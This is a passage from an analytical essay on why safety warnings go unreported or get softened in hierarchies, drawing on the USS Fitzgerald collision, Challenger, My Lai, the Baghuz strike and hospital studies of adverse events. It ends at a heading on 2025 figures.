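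People also bring beliefs about speaking up from previous jobs, and may never test them in the current one. Detert and Edmondson identified five such beliefs in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), which combined interviews at a large technology company with later surveys. Employees believed that a boss who helped design a procedure takes criticism of it personally, that they need solid data or a solution before raising a problem, that they should not go over the boss's head, that they should not embarrass the boss in front of others, and that speaking up harms careers. People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after Detert and Edmondson controlled for other known influences.

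The belief about solid data is especially harmful to incident reporting because the first sign of trouble is usually ambiguous. This explains why the Army, in several of its procedures, tells people to report before they have the facts. Such instructions probably also make false alarms less embarrassing. An employee who phones at 2 a.m. on their own judgement is claiming that the matter is important, and looks foolish if it isn't, but one who phones because the reading passed the stated figure has made no such claim.

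Local managers affect whether people report incidents, as Edmondson found in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). The study compared eight hospital units, using a survey of how well each team worked and a count of medication errors over six months. Units whose nurse managers gave clearer direction and better coaching had more errors on record, although Edmondson had expected the better teams to make fewer. The rates ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days.

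Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates or the survey results, then observed the units and interviewed the staff. This researcher's ranking of the units by openness closely matched the ranking by recorded errors. In the more open units, nurses described errors as normal and worth discussing, while in others they talked about getting into trouble.

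Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made, so some of the well-led units may have made more. Still, the blind ranking makes openness the more plausible explanation. A low count of reports can therefore mean either that a unit is safe or that its staff are afraid to report. A hospital director who praises the units with the fewest reported errors may be rewarding silence and discouraging reporting in the others.

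### USS Fitzgerald

The collision of USS Fitzgerald in June 2017 is a hard test of the argument for standing duties to report, because the ship had a good one, the captain's 6,000-yard (three-mile) rule. Calling the captain would have taken almost no effort, since he was asleep in a cabin 30 seconds' walk from the bridge, according to ProPublica's *Blame Over Justice*.

The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the bridge, called the captain once, at 00:33. Investigators reconstructed what else happened on that watch, and the US Navy published a timeline in October 2017.

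| Time | Ships within the three-mile limit | Did the officer call the captain? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23:50 | One, overtaken on the left | No |
| 00:00 | Two | No |
| 00:15 | One | No |
| 00:33 | Four, the nearest at 1,500 yards | Yes |
| 00:58 | Three | No |
| 01:08 | Three, the nearest at about 650 yards | No |
| 01:17 to 01:25 | ACX Crystal and two others | No |
| 01:30 | Collision with ACX Crystal | |

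The officer had therefore already failed to make required calls on three occasions before the one at 00:33. By then the ship's navigation system showed five vessels crossing ahead and two more going the same way, and the Fitzgerald had to leave its planned route to get around them. It looks as though the officer treated a mandatory rule as discretionary, calling when the traffic seemed difficult but not when it seemed manageable.

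The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the officer about the last and most important omission. According to its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), the officer had calculated that the ACX Crystal would pass 1,500 yards behind the Fitzgerald. The officer was comfortable with that distance, turned to the next ship, and planned to give the captain an "after the fact report". The NTSB called this a deliberate breach of explicit instructions.

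In the model, this is an ordinary decision by someone who thinks *p* is very low. The Navy concluded that the officer had confused the ACX Crystal with another vessel that was due to pass farther off, so the estimate rested on a faulty picture of the traffic. Someone who misjudges the situation will also misjudge whether it deserves a call, so discretion fails in the cases where a second opinion would help most. The three-mile rule required a call either way, because even the ship the officer thought they were tracking was, at 1,500 yards, well inside the limit.

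Calling the captain might well have prevented the collision. On the Navy's timeline, the officer made the calculation at 01:17, thirteen minutes before the ships collided. The NTSB found that the Fitzgerald turned ten degrees to the right at about 01:22 and would otherwise have passed about 1,000 yards ahead of the ACX Crystal. It could not establish the reason for the turn. A captain woken at 01:17 could have been on the bridge before the turn. The NTSB thought the captain would probably have made the officer act, and that this could have averted the accident.

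### The captain's sleep

Calling the captain meant interrupting the captain's sleep, and the captain had made it clear that sleep mattered. Before leaving the bridge at about 23:00, the captain changed another of the rules for when the officer had to call. The officer normally had to call if the ship strayed more than a set distance from its planned route, and the captain doubled that distance for the night. According to the NTSB, the captain did this to give the officer more room to avoid traffic and to "get a little more sleep before the next day".

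The change left the three-mile rule in place, and it was reasonable, since a ship avoiding traffic will often leave its route. The crew had also had a long day, and the officer of the deck had been up since 04:00 apart from a one-hour nap before the watch. But an officer who learns that the captain has relaxed one rule in order to sleep may conclude that calls under the other rules are unwelcome too. Although no investigator established that the officer reasoned this way, the general risk is real, because a superior can make subordinates more afraid of raising a false alarm without meaning to and without changing the duty to report.

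The three-mile rule was also demanding in such busy water. The timeline has six occasions for a call between 23:50 and 01:08, or about one every quarter of an hour. An officer who followed the rule would have kept the captain awake for most of the watch, but the captain would have learned from the calls that this stretch of sea needed a senior officer on the bridge. The NTSB said that the captain should have assigned a more experienced officer to help.

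### What had become normal on the ship

The officer's failure to call the captain that night was part of a wider pattern. Rear Admiral Brian Fort led an internal Navy investigation, which the Navy kept from the public until journalists obtained it. Sailors told investigators that they knew of other times when ships had come close enough to require calling the captain and nobody had done so. Navy Times' *Worse than you thought* (2019) reports that Fort described violations of the captain's standing orders as "numerous, almost routine". In one case, an officer starting a watch in poor visibility had to steer clear of a ship that the previous watch had not been tracking, and never told the captain.

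The captain had little chance to notice this first-hand. In 78 days at sea between February and May 2017, the ship's commanding officer was on the bridge only four times between 22:00 and 06:00, according to Military Times' *A warship doomed by confusion, indecision, and ultimately panic on the bridge* (2019). The captain's predecessor was in command for most of that time.

On 10 May, five weeks before the collision, a junior officer near Sasebo in Japan became confused by the surrounding traffic and called the previous captain to the bridge. The captain set a course behind the nearest ship and left. A second ship then appeared from behind the first, and the junior officer sounded the danger signal and put the engines into full reverse. The junior officer had reported upward this time, but the captain dealt with only part of the problem. Fort believed that a proper review of this near miss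 might have uncovered the weaknesses that later contributed to the collision. The previous captain told Navy Times that the incident was not a near-collision and that the bridge team had reacted appropriately.

Sailors had other reasons to think speaking up was futile. In a survey in early 2017, one wrote that the crew were exhausted "mentally and physically", and others complained about communication and senior leaders. Military Times reports that the previous captain told Fort's team the results were generally satisfactory and decided against holding group discussions about them. Trust between colleagues was also poor. The officer of the deck avoided talking to the combat information centre because its staff had given bad information before.

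Penalties came only after people had died in the USS Fitzgerald collision. The officer of the deck pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty and received three months on half pay and a letter of reprimand, according to CBS News' *USS Fitzgerald officer pleads guilty in deadly collision* (2018). The officer admitted in the plea to breaking the captain's standing orders several times that night, according to a news report quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute. The Navy also charged the captain and another junior officer, but later told families it would drop those cases and issue letters of censure instead, ProPublica reported.

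If breaches were almost routine, officers are unlikely to have expected punishment for a missed call on an uneventful night. The written rule covered every ship inside three miles, but in practice officers were punished only when the outcome was bad. In the model, a wide range of events is still not worth reporting under such a penalty, and the penalty has little effect on an officer who puts the chance of a collision near zero.

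### What a precise duty could have changed

Better wording would have made little difference, because the order already included a number, a deadline and what to do when in doubt. Its one gap, in the version that Defense News' *The Drift* published, is that it states the captain "shall be notified" but not by whom. The NTSB treated the call as the officer of the deck's job, and the officer evidently did too.

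The captain could have enforced the reporting rule, because missed calls left evidence. NTSB investigators looked at screenshots from the ship's navigation system and found numerous vessels inside the captain's limits. The captain or a deputy could have spent a few minutes each morning comparing such records with the calls received overnight. Even an occasional check would have shown, before any accident, that officers were ignoring the rule, and would have made a small consequence likely for every missed call.

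Requiring a second person to call the captain might also have helped. About ten minutes before the collision, the junior officer of the deck saw the ACX Crystal, realised it would cross the Fitzgerald's path, and recommended slowing down. The officer of the deck refused, saying it would make the situation worse. Their disagreement was a clear case of doubt, but the order to call when in doubt was addressed to the officer of the deck, who seems to have had none. If the junior officer had also been required to call whenever the two disagreed about avoiding a ship, the captain would probably have heard about this disagreement. Calling would have been uncomfortable for a junior officer, but a firm duty would have made it look less like disloyalty.

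Another possibility is a narrower trigger, like the one on the ACX Crystal, where the officer on watch had to call the master if unable to keep at least one mile from other ships. One mile is about 2,000 yards, so the same limit on the Fitzgerald would still have covered the four ships at 00:33, the pass at 650 yards and the ACX Crystal itself, with fewer calls overall. Officers might have taken the rule more seriously if it had interrupted the captain less often. But the narrower rule may not have prompted a call even on the ACX Crystal. Its master had also left orders to call if in doubt, and the officer on watch was worried enough to flash a signal lamp at the Fitzgerald about three minutes before the collision. The NTSB's account of those minutes includes no call to the master.

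A reporting duty could not have made the crew report ships they had not noticed. Staff in the combat information centre told the NTSB that no ships were close enough to need plotting, although the ship's own systems showed otherwise. They had switched off the radar's automatic tracking because people believed it caused faults. Navy Times (2019) reports Fort's testimony that one sailor was pressing a button about 1,000 times an hour to follow four or five vessels by hand, when the radar could have tracked 50 automatically. These failures help explain why nobody in the centre corrected the officer of the deck, but they don't explain why the officer did not call about the ACX Crystal, having already been given a calculated distance that required a call.

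The executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, was the most senior person to keep quiet that night, and he had no duty to report. He told the NTSB that he did not trust the officer of the deck, whom he considered below average and overconfident. He had not told the captain and could not fully explain why, but said he had trusted the captain's judgement of the officer more than his own. It would be hard to define a factual trigger for reporting a doubt like this, and a colleague's competence is among the things people at work most often keep quiet about. The captain told investigators that the ship had many young officers whose performance he had not personally observed.

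## How reports are softened or stopped on the way up

On USS Fitzgerald, the officer on the bridge could reach the captain with a single phone call. In most organisations, a report passes through several people before it reaches someone who can act, and any of them can shorten it, tone it down or stop it. Even if every witness reports immediately, senior people may hear nothing, or hear a version that gives them no reason to act.

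### Why hierarchies distort reports

The economist Gordon Tullock, who had worked for nine years in the US Foreign Service, compared messages inside a hierarchy to the game in which children whisper a sentence down a line. According to the economics website Econlib, Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and that complicated messages suffer more. This can happen without any bad motive, but Tullock thought that motives made it worse because officials gain favour by pleasing their superiors. Nobody can therefore assume that officials will send up an accurate summary of unwelcome facts, as Mises Wire explains the argument.

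Anthony Downs, a consultant to the RAND Corporation, set out a similar theory in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), which summarised the ideas that became his book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He held that officials inevitably distort what they pass up, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level. Distortions partly cancel when one official exaggerates and the next plays down, but they add up when every official wants to look competent and makes the news sound a little better. The people at the top then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

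In 1962, William Read compared managers' accounts of their hardest problems at work with what their bosses thought those problems were. The more a manager wanted promotion, the less accurate the boss's picture tended to be, especially if the manager did not trust the boss. According to *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, a 1973 study also linked ambition to distortion, but two others from the 1970s concluded that ambition mattered little. Several studies supported the link with trust. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* also calls the overall evidence inconsistent, but accepts that ambition and distrust both seem to increase filtering. If trust matters more, replacing ambitious managers will help less than changing how bosses react to problems.

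Senior managers may not notice any of this. Tourish and Robson (2003), in *Critical upward feedback in organisations*, found that informal criticism from below was mostly absent, and that the feedback that reached senior managers was too positive. The managers overestimated how much feedback they received and were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted. Asking senior managers whether bad news reaches them is therefore a poor way to find out.

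People who relay reports have the strongest reason to edit them when the reports concern their own conduct. *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018) compares complaints that citizens posted publicly online with internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and upper-level officials. The agency tended to conceal complaints of corruption that implicated lower-tier officials or their associates, mostly by leaving out the wrongdoing. Pan and Chen could detect the omissions only because the original complaints were public. Few organisations have a comparable record of the original reports.

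### The arithmetic of relays

Suppose a warning has to go through five relays, and each passes it on with probability 0.8. If their decisions are independent, the chance that it reaches the top is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If a warning has to pass through five levels and each level passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, about two-thirds of warnings never reach the top. For 80% to reach the top, each level would have to pass on about 96%.

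A second chain helps because the warning is lost only if both chains fail. The chance of that is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 45%, so the warning arrives about 55% of the time. A direct line with only one relay is more likely to deliver the warning than both chains together.

| Arrangement | Chance that the warning arrives |
| --- | --- |
| One chain of five relays | 33% |
| Two chains of five that share their top two relays | 49% |
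| Two chains of five that share their top relay | 52% |
| Two fully independent chains of five | 55% |
| One direct line | 80% |

It would take five independent chains to beat the direct line, since four would deliver just under 80%.

Real chains are rarely independent. They often meet at the same senior manager, as in the table's shared chains. Relays also read the same documents, work to the same schedule and hear what their colleagues have decided. Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone finds the same 80% of warnings convincing and passes them on, and nobody passes on the rest. Each relay still passes on 80% of warnings, but a single chain now delivers 80% instead of 33%, and a second chain adds nothing. Shared judgement can therefore make one chain more reliable than the simple calculation suggests, but a backup nearly worthless. The lost warnings are those that nobody finds convincing,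 and warnings of a new kind of danger are often unconvincing at first.

The same multiplication applies to reports that arrive in a weaker form. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, and the five people who pass the report up each cut the figure by a fifth because the engineer seems a little alarmist. The director hears 3.3%. If the director would have stopped work at 5%, these modest cuts have together changed the decision.

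Someone passing on a report may summarise it honestly, leaving out detail to save the reader's time. A softened report still describes the incident but makes it sound less serious or more settled than it is. Suppression means deliberately keeping a superior from learning what happened. A superior who sees only the final version may be unable to tell these apart, but they have different remedies. A better form, for example, may improve an honest summary but will not stop a commander who is hiding a crime.

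### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced engineers' concern about the joint to tests in 1977.

A warning from the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had to pass through three NASA managers before it reached headquarters. Thiokol's management reported to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Mulloy reported to Stanley Reinartz, also at Marshall, and Reinartz reported to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Aldrich's superior was Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters. NASA called headquarters Level I, Aldrich's office Level II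 and the projects at Marshall Level III.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and came back with damage at several joints. Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis, which Mulloy took to a review at Marshall as an 18-page briefing. The briefing warned that low temperatures made hot gas more likely to blow past a seal, but it concluded that the condition was acceptable. By the time the matter reached headquarters on 21 February, the 18 pages had become a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and did not mention temperature.

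The chart is the best example in the case of honest summarising, since it gave the same conclusion as the longer analysis. But it left out the main reason to doubt that conclusion, and it was wrong about redundancy, because NASA had decided in December 1982 that it could not rely on the second O-ring as a backup. Commissioners found no deliberate deception in a later briefing on the seals, in July 1985, but thought the briefing had "obviously misled" Moore.

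Headquarters could have learned about the joint in several other ways, as the Rogers Commission showed when it examined NASA's reporting rules.

| Route to senior managers | What the rules required | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem reports | Until 1983, Marshall had to report all problems with flight-critical hardware to Level II. From March 1983, it had to report only problems with shared hardware or physical connections between components | No Marshall problem list from 1984 or 1985 went to Level II management |
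| Launch constraints | Project offices had to tell Level II about any safety issue serious enough to justify not launching | Mulloy imposed one in July 1985 and waived it six times in a row. Nobody told Level II |
| In-flight anomalies | A 1981 letter seemed to require reports to Level II, but people could have thought the 1983 change replaced it | Marshall did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its reports to Level II |
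| Flight readiness reviews | Reviewers had to address all problems and constraints before each flight | The papers for Challenger's last flight did not mention the O-rings |

Marshall therefore had no duty to report most safety problems, an unclear duty to report anomalies, and a clear duty to report launch constraints, which it broke. NASA's director of safety at Houston had proposed the 1983 change, and later said it was meant to streamline a system whose old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was in regular operation. Without that change, Marshall would still have had to report the joint's problems and any trend in them, whatever Mulloy thought of their importance. Marshall might have broken that rule too, but a recipient can more easily notice a missing monthly report than a missing report of a constraint they have never heard of.

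### The phone call about parachutes

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would fall well below freezing overnight. They recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F. After the first of two teleconferences, Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, phoned him to suggest telling Aldrich. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he had decided himself not to take the matter to Aldrich's level. That evening, after Marshall's managers had challenged the data, Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves for about half an hour and then recommended launching, against the views of their engineers.

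At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone about the ships that were to collect the used boosters. High seas were driving them away, and NASA might lose parachutes and other parts. The written launch criteria required managers to discuss the weather in the recovery area if it was outside set limits, but they included no limit for the temperature of the joint. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings to Aldrich. He later testified that nobody had violated the launch criteria and that the O-rings were a Level III issue which Marshall had resolved.

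Aldrich heard about the possible loss of some parachutes because it was on a list. The O-rings were not on it, so whether he heard about them depended on the judgement of two managers who had already decided they were safe. A temperature limit would have been hard to write in advance because Thiokol and Marshall disagreed about the data. But NASA could have required managers to tell Levels I and II whenever a contractor recommended against launching, even if the contractor later withdrew the recommendation. That rule would have applied regardless of anyone's view of the engineering.

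At around 5 a.m. on launch day, Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard how the dispute had ended. Lucas said Reinartz told him that some people at Thiokol had been concerned about the weather, and that everyone had discussed it thoroughly and agreed there was no problem. This softened the report, because Lucas heard about the concern but not that most of Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known this. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all said that they had not known of Thiokol's objections at all. People's claims after a disaster about how they would have acted are weak evidence, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed managers would have launched.

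Communication may not have been the main problem. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the commission's "bad communication" thesis has dominated discussion of the accident. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the commission's work in 1986, put more blame on years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol. Some of the commission's own evidence supports this view. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters directly on every known case of O-ring damage. The commission concluded that headquarters had heard enough to require a fix before the next flight, but flights continued.

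The two explanations are compatible. Mulloy and Reinartz seem to have believed that the joint was safe, which was a technical error. Because they also decided what Aldrich heard, nobody above them had a chance to correct it on the last night. The August briefing is better evidence against relying on reporting alone, since it shows that a detailed warning can reach the top without changing the decision.

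### My Lai

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers from a task force in the Americal Division killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians in Son My village, many of them in the hamlet that the Army called My Lai (4). An Army inquiry led by Lieutenant General William Peers later examined the killings and the failure to report them. It found that people had suppressed information "at every command level" within the division, some knowingly and others not, according to the findings reproduced by Famous Trials, an online archive of trial records.

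The American command in Vietnam had issued Directive 20-4, which required personnel to report war crimes. According to Famous Trials, the inquiry cited it against Captain Ernest Medina, the company's commander, for failing to report that South Vietnamese police had killed suspects that day. But the directive relied mainly on soldiers telling their commanding officer, which gave an honest soldier little help if that officer was implicated. The men of this company had to report to Medina, who had been in the hamlet during the operation. Members of one unit were also told not to discuss what had happened.

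One report did reach division headquarters, through another chain of command. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot who had seen the killings from the air, complained to his superiors in the aviation unit, who passed the complaint up. According to Digital History's *Summary of Peers Report*, the inquiry thought it likely that the division's two senior generals received a muted version, which still included the allegation that soldiers had killed civilians indiscriminately. The generals assigned the investigation to Colonel Oran Henderson, who commanded the brigade responsible for the operation.

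Henderson then claimed to have investigated thoroughly, questioned all the commanders and many of the soldiers, and found nobody except Thompson who had seen anything unusual. The inquiry found that this account was false and that Henderson had concealed war crimes. His account is the clearest case of deliberate suppression here, because he misrepresented his investigation in response to a specific allegation. Medina had meanwhile objected to an order to take the company back to the hamlet, and the inquiry treated his objection as obstruction.

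The local South Vietnamese district chief separately reported that American forces had killed about 500 civilians. Henderson learned of this report in mid-April and, according to the findings reproduced by Famous Trials, did not investigate it either. South Vietnamese officials also tried discreetly to tell American commanders how serious the crimes were, but got no response.

Thompson's complaint and the district chief's report began with different witnesses and travelled through different organisations, one of them foreign, so on paper they were close to the two independent chains in the arithmetic. But they were no longer independent once both reached Henderson, who had to decide whether to believe them and had a strong personal interest in dismissing them.

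The story reached senior officials in Washington a year later, when Ronald Ridenhour, a former soldier who had heard about the killings from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress and the Pentagon. The Peers inquiry still had trouble getting the facts because six officers who had held key positions refused to testify and several documents from the time had vanished from American files, according to Famous Trials. The Nation's *The Untold Story of My Lai* argues that the inquiry's report itself protected General William Westmoreland, the top commander in Vietnam, by quoting rules on protecting civilians that did not apply to areas under long-term Communist control.

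At My Lai, people at several levels broke an existing duty to report. A more precise rule about what to report would have changed little, since nobody could reasonably have doubted that mass killing was reportable. The system lacked a recipient outside the division who would automatically get every allegation.

### Baghuz and the current American rule

On 18 March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near Baghuz, Islamic State's last territory in Syria. In November 2021, The New York Times reported that an Air Force lawyer, Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, had quickly flagged the strike as a possible war crime and told superiors that the rules required an independent investigation. Korsak also ordered units to preserve the video.

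When no such investigation followed, Korsak contacted the Air Force's criminal investigators. According to the Times, they replied that they usually looked into civilian casualties only if there was a risk of media attention or local outcry. Korsak then went to the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office began an inquiry. The newspaper reported that the inquiry's findings stalled and that all mention of the strike was removed from them. Korsak eventually wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

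After the article appeared, the defence secretary ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett of the Army. In conclusions published in May 2022, Garrett accepted that several levels of command had failed to follow the rules for reporting civilian casualties, which had caused long delays. But he found no violation of the law of war and no evidence that anyone had delayed reports to hide what had happened. He also concluded that the strike had killed four civilians, far fewer than the Times's account suggested.

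Korsak cited the duty to report, so it was known, but people disagreed about whether the facts had triggered it and how much investigation it required. If Garrett was right, the military's first decision about the strike was defensible, but getting a public answer still took three years and a newspaper article. A reporting rule should settle such questions early, even when the answer is that nobody broke the law.

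The Defense Department reissued its law-of-war rule in July 2020 as Directive 2311.01. Military personnel and civilian employees must report a "reportable incident" through their chain of command. An incident is reportable if a unit commander or other responsible official determines, based on credible information, that it potentially involves a violation of the law of war. The official has to decide only that the information merits further review, not that a violation occurred.

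This threshold is low, and it rightly separates reporting an allegation from proving it, but someone still has to decide that the information is credible. The previous version, from 2006, covered any possible, suspected or alleged violation for which there was credible information, and its definition did not require an official to make that determination. Read literally, the newer wording gives the person passing a report up more control over whether the duty applies. A commander who sincerely cannot believe that their own troops committed a crime may decide that an accurate report is not credible.

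The drafters had a reason to set some threshold, since enemy propaganda regularly includes invented atrocities. But the enemy's radio broadcasts about a massacre at My Lai were substantially true. A stricter rule could automatically treat allegations from certain sources as credible, such as a military lawyer or an eyewitness from the same forces. The commander would then have to forward the allegation but could attach an opinion.

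### Direct lines and parallel recipients

Downs thought that top officials need duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle levels of the hierarchy, even though both look inefficient, because otherwise they cannot tell how much the official channel distorts what reaches them. A direct line should reduce distortion because the report passes through fewer levels, and it saves time. It works best when the recipient has the authority to act and no stake in the answer. Korsak reached two offices outside the ordinary chain, but neither produced a timely result.

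Reporting directly to the top can also leave out someone who needs to know. The August 1985 briefing on the O-rings went from Marshall to headquarters without involving Aldrich, who ran the programme and might have connected the briefing with other information. He told the Rogers Commission that this was a critical breakdown in the process. A report that goes straight to the top should therefore also go to the levels in between, without waiting for their approval.

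When a report goes to several people at once, each may leave it to someone else to act, as bystanders do. Lucas knew something about the dispute over Challenger and spoke to both Moore and Aldrich before the launch, but did not mention it. He told the commission that passing on such things was Reinartz's job and that it was "not the reporting channel" for a centre director to do so. An additional recipient helps only if they have a duty of their own, such as confirming that the decision-maker has received the report.

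Parallel recipients also need some independence. Marshall had a reliability and quality office, but its head reported to the director of engineering, who oversaw development of the hardware the office was meant to check. Nobody invited safety staff to the teleconference the night before the launch. In Downs's theory, officials called "advocates" judge fairly within their own organisation but take its side against outsiders. The Rogers Commission described something similar at Marshall, where managers tended to keep serious problems inside the center and try to solve them there. Two recipients at Marshall would probably have shared that habit.

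### Who may close a report

An organisation can also let the people who pass a report up comment on it but forbid them to stop or close it. The O-ring problem shows why such a rule matters. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in Marshall's tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Rogers Commission asked why, Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had written the request, answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's director of engineering had wanted to clear problems that had been open for a long time.

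Mulloy and a colleague testified that they rejected the request. But staff who ran the tracking system marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, apparently by mistake. Nobody had decided that the joint was safe, but because of this entry the quality representative at the readiness reviews, who normally reminded managers of open problems, gave no reminder about this one.

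A better rule would require two people to agree before closing a serious report, one of them either the reporter or an engineer with no responsibility for the schedule. The system would also keep the original text and attach it to every summary. Moore could then have opened Thiokol's longer analysis from the one-page chart, although a busy manager might not have. Putting the reporter's own statement of the worst plausible outcome on the first page would help more than attaching the original text.

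None of this guarantees honesty, because a relay can still write a misleading comment or pressure the reporter to withdraw the report. Random, unannounced checks on subordinates' work, which Tullock suggested, would help. An auditor could compare twenty original reports a month with what reached the top.

### Why some filtering is necessary

Mulloy had a reasonable point when he told the Rogers Commission that his level dealt with many problems that Aldrich and Moore never heard about. If an organisation has five layers below the chief executive, and everyone above the bottom layer supervises six people, the bottom layer has 7,776 people. If each of them sent the chief executive one concern a month, the chief executive would have to read more than 250 every day. Middle managers can also fix problems and explain technical language, and they may know that a worrying reading comes from a broken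 instrument. According to Econlib's *Bureaucratic information gathering*, a larger organisation gathers more information than any individual could but passes it on less reliably, so in theory there is a best size, though nobody knows what it is.

This is a good argument for letting relays sort and shorten most reports. It is much weaker for the few kinds of event that senior people have said in advance they always want to hear about, provided the list is short enough not to overload them. For those events, a relay can recommend that the chief executive do nothing, but the report must still reach the chief executive. The chief executive might spend ten minutes reading about an incident that the manager had already handled correctly, but a contractor's recommendation against a launch is rare and serious enough to justify those ten minutes every time.

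## How much gets reported under mandatory and voluntary systems

The number of reports depends on both how many events happened and what share of them people reported, which is called the *capture rate*. A hospital that receives 30 reports of patient harm in a year may have had 300 harmful events and a capture rate of 10%, or 60 events and a capture rate of 50%. Working out the capture rate requires a count of events that doesn't rely on those reports.

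Trends in reports are as hard to interpret as totals. Suppose harm at the hospital falls by a fifth while the share that gets reported rises from 10% to 15%. The number of reports then goes up by a fifth (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), so the hospital looks more dangerous even though it has become safer and more candid. Edmondson's well-led nursing units, which had high error counts, may also have been safer and more candid than the others.

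The second count usually comes from records kept for another purpose, such as medical charts, insurance claims or household surveys. These miss events too, but two incomplete counts can give an estimate of the total. If chart reviewers find 80 events, staff report 20, and 16 appear in both, then staff reported 20% of the events the reviewers found. If staff were equally likely to report the events the reviewers missed, their 20 reports are also 20% of the total, which is about 100. This assumption often fails because conspicuous events are easier for both methods to find. The true total is then higher than the estimate, and the capture rate is lower.

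### Harm that hospital staff did not report

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much patient harm is recorded by American hospitals' incident reporting systems. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined the records of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who had left hospital in October 2008. Physicians identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had recorded each event. Hospitals answered for 293 events and had recorded 40 of them, or 14%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since the inspectors asked two years later and some hospitals may have lost reports or been unwilling to release them.

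When staff used their judgement about what to report, the share of events reported did not differ significantly between serious and temporary harm. The reporting systems had recorded only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, and none of the five that were on the National Quality Forum's list of serious reportable events. The unreported events included a fatal case of septic shock and four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

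Administrators told the inspectors why they thought staff had not reported events. For 62% of all the events, they thought staff had not seen anything reportable, most often because nobody had made an obvious error or because the harm was a known side effect. For another 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not this time. Administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported all of this second group, the capture rate would have reached 38%. The administrators were guessing at other people's reasons, and they are unlikely to suggest that staff were afraid of management. Still, their main explanation fits the details. Staff reported only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infection. According to the main report, they reported every patient fall, although a companion memo lists one fall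 in Indiana that no system recorded. Falls are sudden and visible, and hospitals train staff to report them.

Administrators at 34 of the hospitals said they expected staff to report any harm, and even circumstances that could lead to harm, so these systems were not purely voluntary. Yet none of the 34 kept a list of events that staff had to report. In the lawyers' terms, staff were working under a very broad standard with no rules to make it definite. But a list can narrow what people report. For 9% of the events, administrators said staff had not reported them because they were not on the hospital's mandatory list.

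### Comparing methods in the same hospitals

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in the same 795 patient records from October 2004. The first was each hospital's own voluntary reporting system. The second was a set of automated checks on the diagnosis codes that hospitals record at discharge. The third was the Global Trigger Tool, a method of chart review in which nurses or pharmacists look for clues, such as an antidote or an abnormal blood test, and then check whether the patient was harmed. (These clues are called "triggers", which is unrelated to the trigger of a reporting duty.) A physician confirms each finding.

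Chart review, automated checks and voluntary staff reports together found 393 harmful events at the three hospitals. Chart review accounted for 354, automated checks for 35 and staff reports for 4, or 1%. At one of the hospitals, a local team also reviewed everything known about each patient. Of the patients this fuller review showed had been harmed, chart review had identified 95% and staff reports none.

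All three hospitals had won outside recognition for their patient safety work, so neglect does not explain the result. They were also large referral centres with complicated patients. Classen and colleagues counted any physical injury that was caused by care and needed extra monitoring or treatment, preventable or not. A nurse could reasonably see many such injuries as a normal part of treatment.

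A Swedish study suggests that chart reviewers and staff notice different things. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 960 records over four years and found 271 harmful events, of which staff had reported 17 (6%) to the voluntary system. Staff filed 24,834 reports in those four years, when the hospital had 128,100 admissions of the kind under review. If the sample was typical, there were about 36,000 harmful events in those admissions, and staff reported about 2,300 of them. Most of the other reports must have been about something else, such as near misses and risks, which often leave no trace in a patient's chart. The share of harmful events reported is therefore a poor measure of how well a system collects warnings.

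Other research is consistent with this. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients* cites a 2016 systematic review in which Hibbert and colleagues concluded that voluntary reporting finds about 4% of the events that trigger-based chart review finds.

### The 2025 figures

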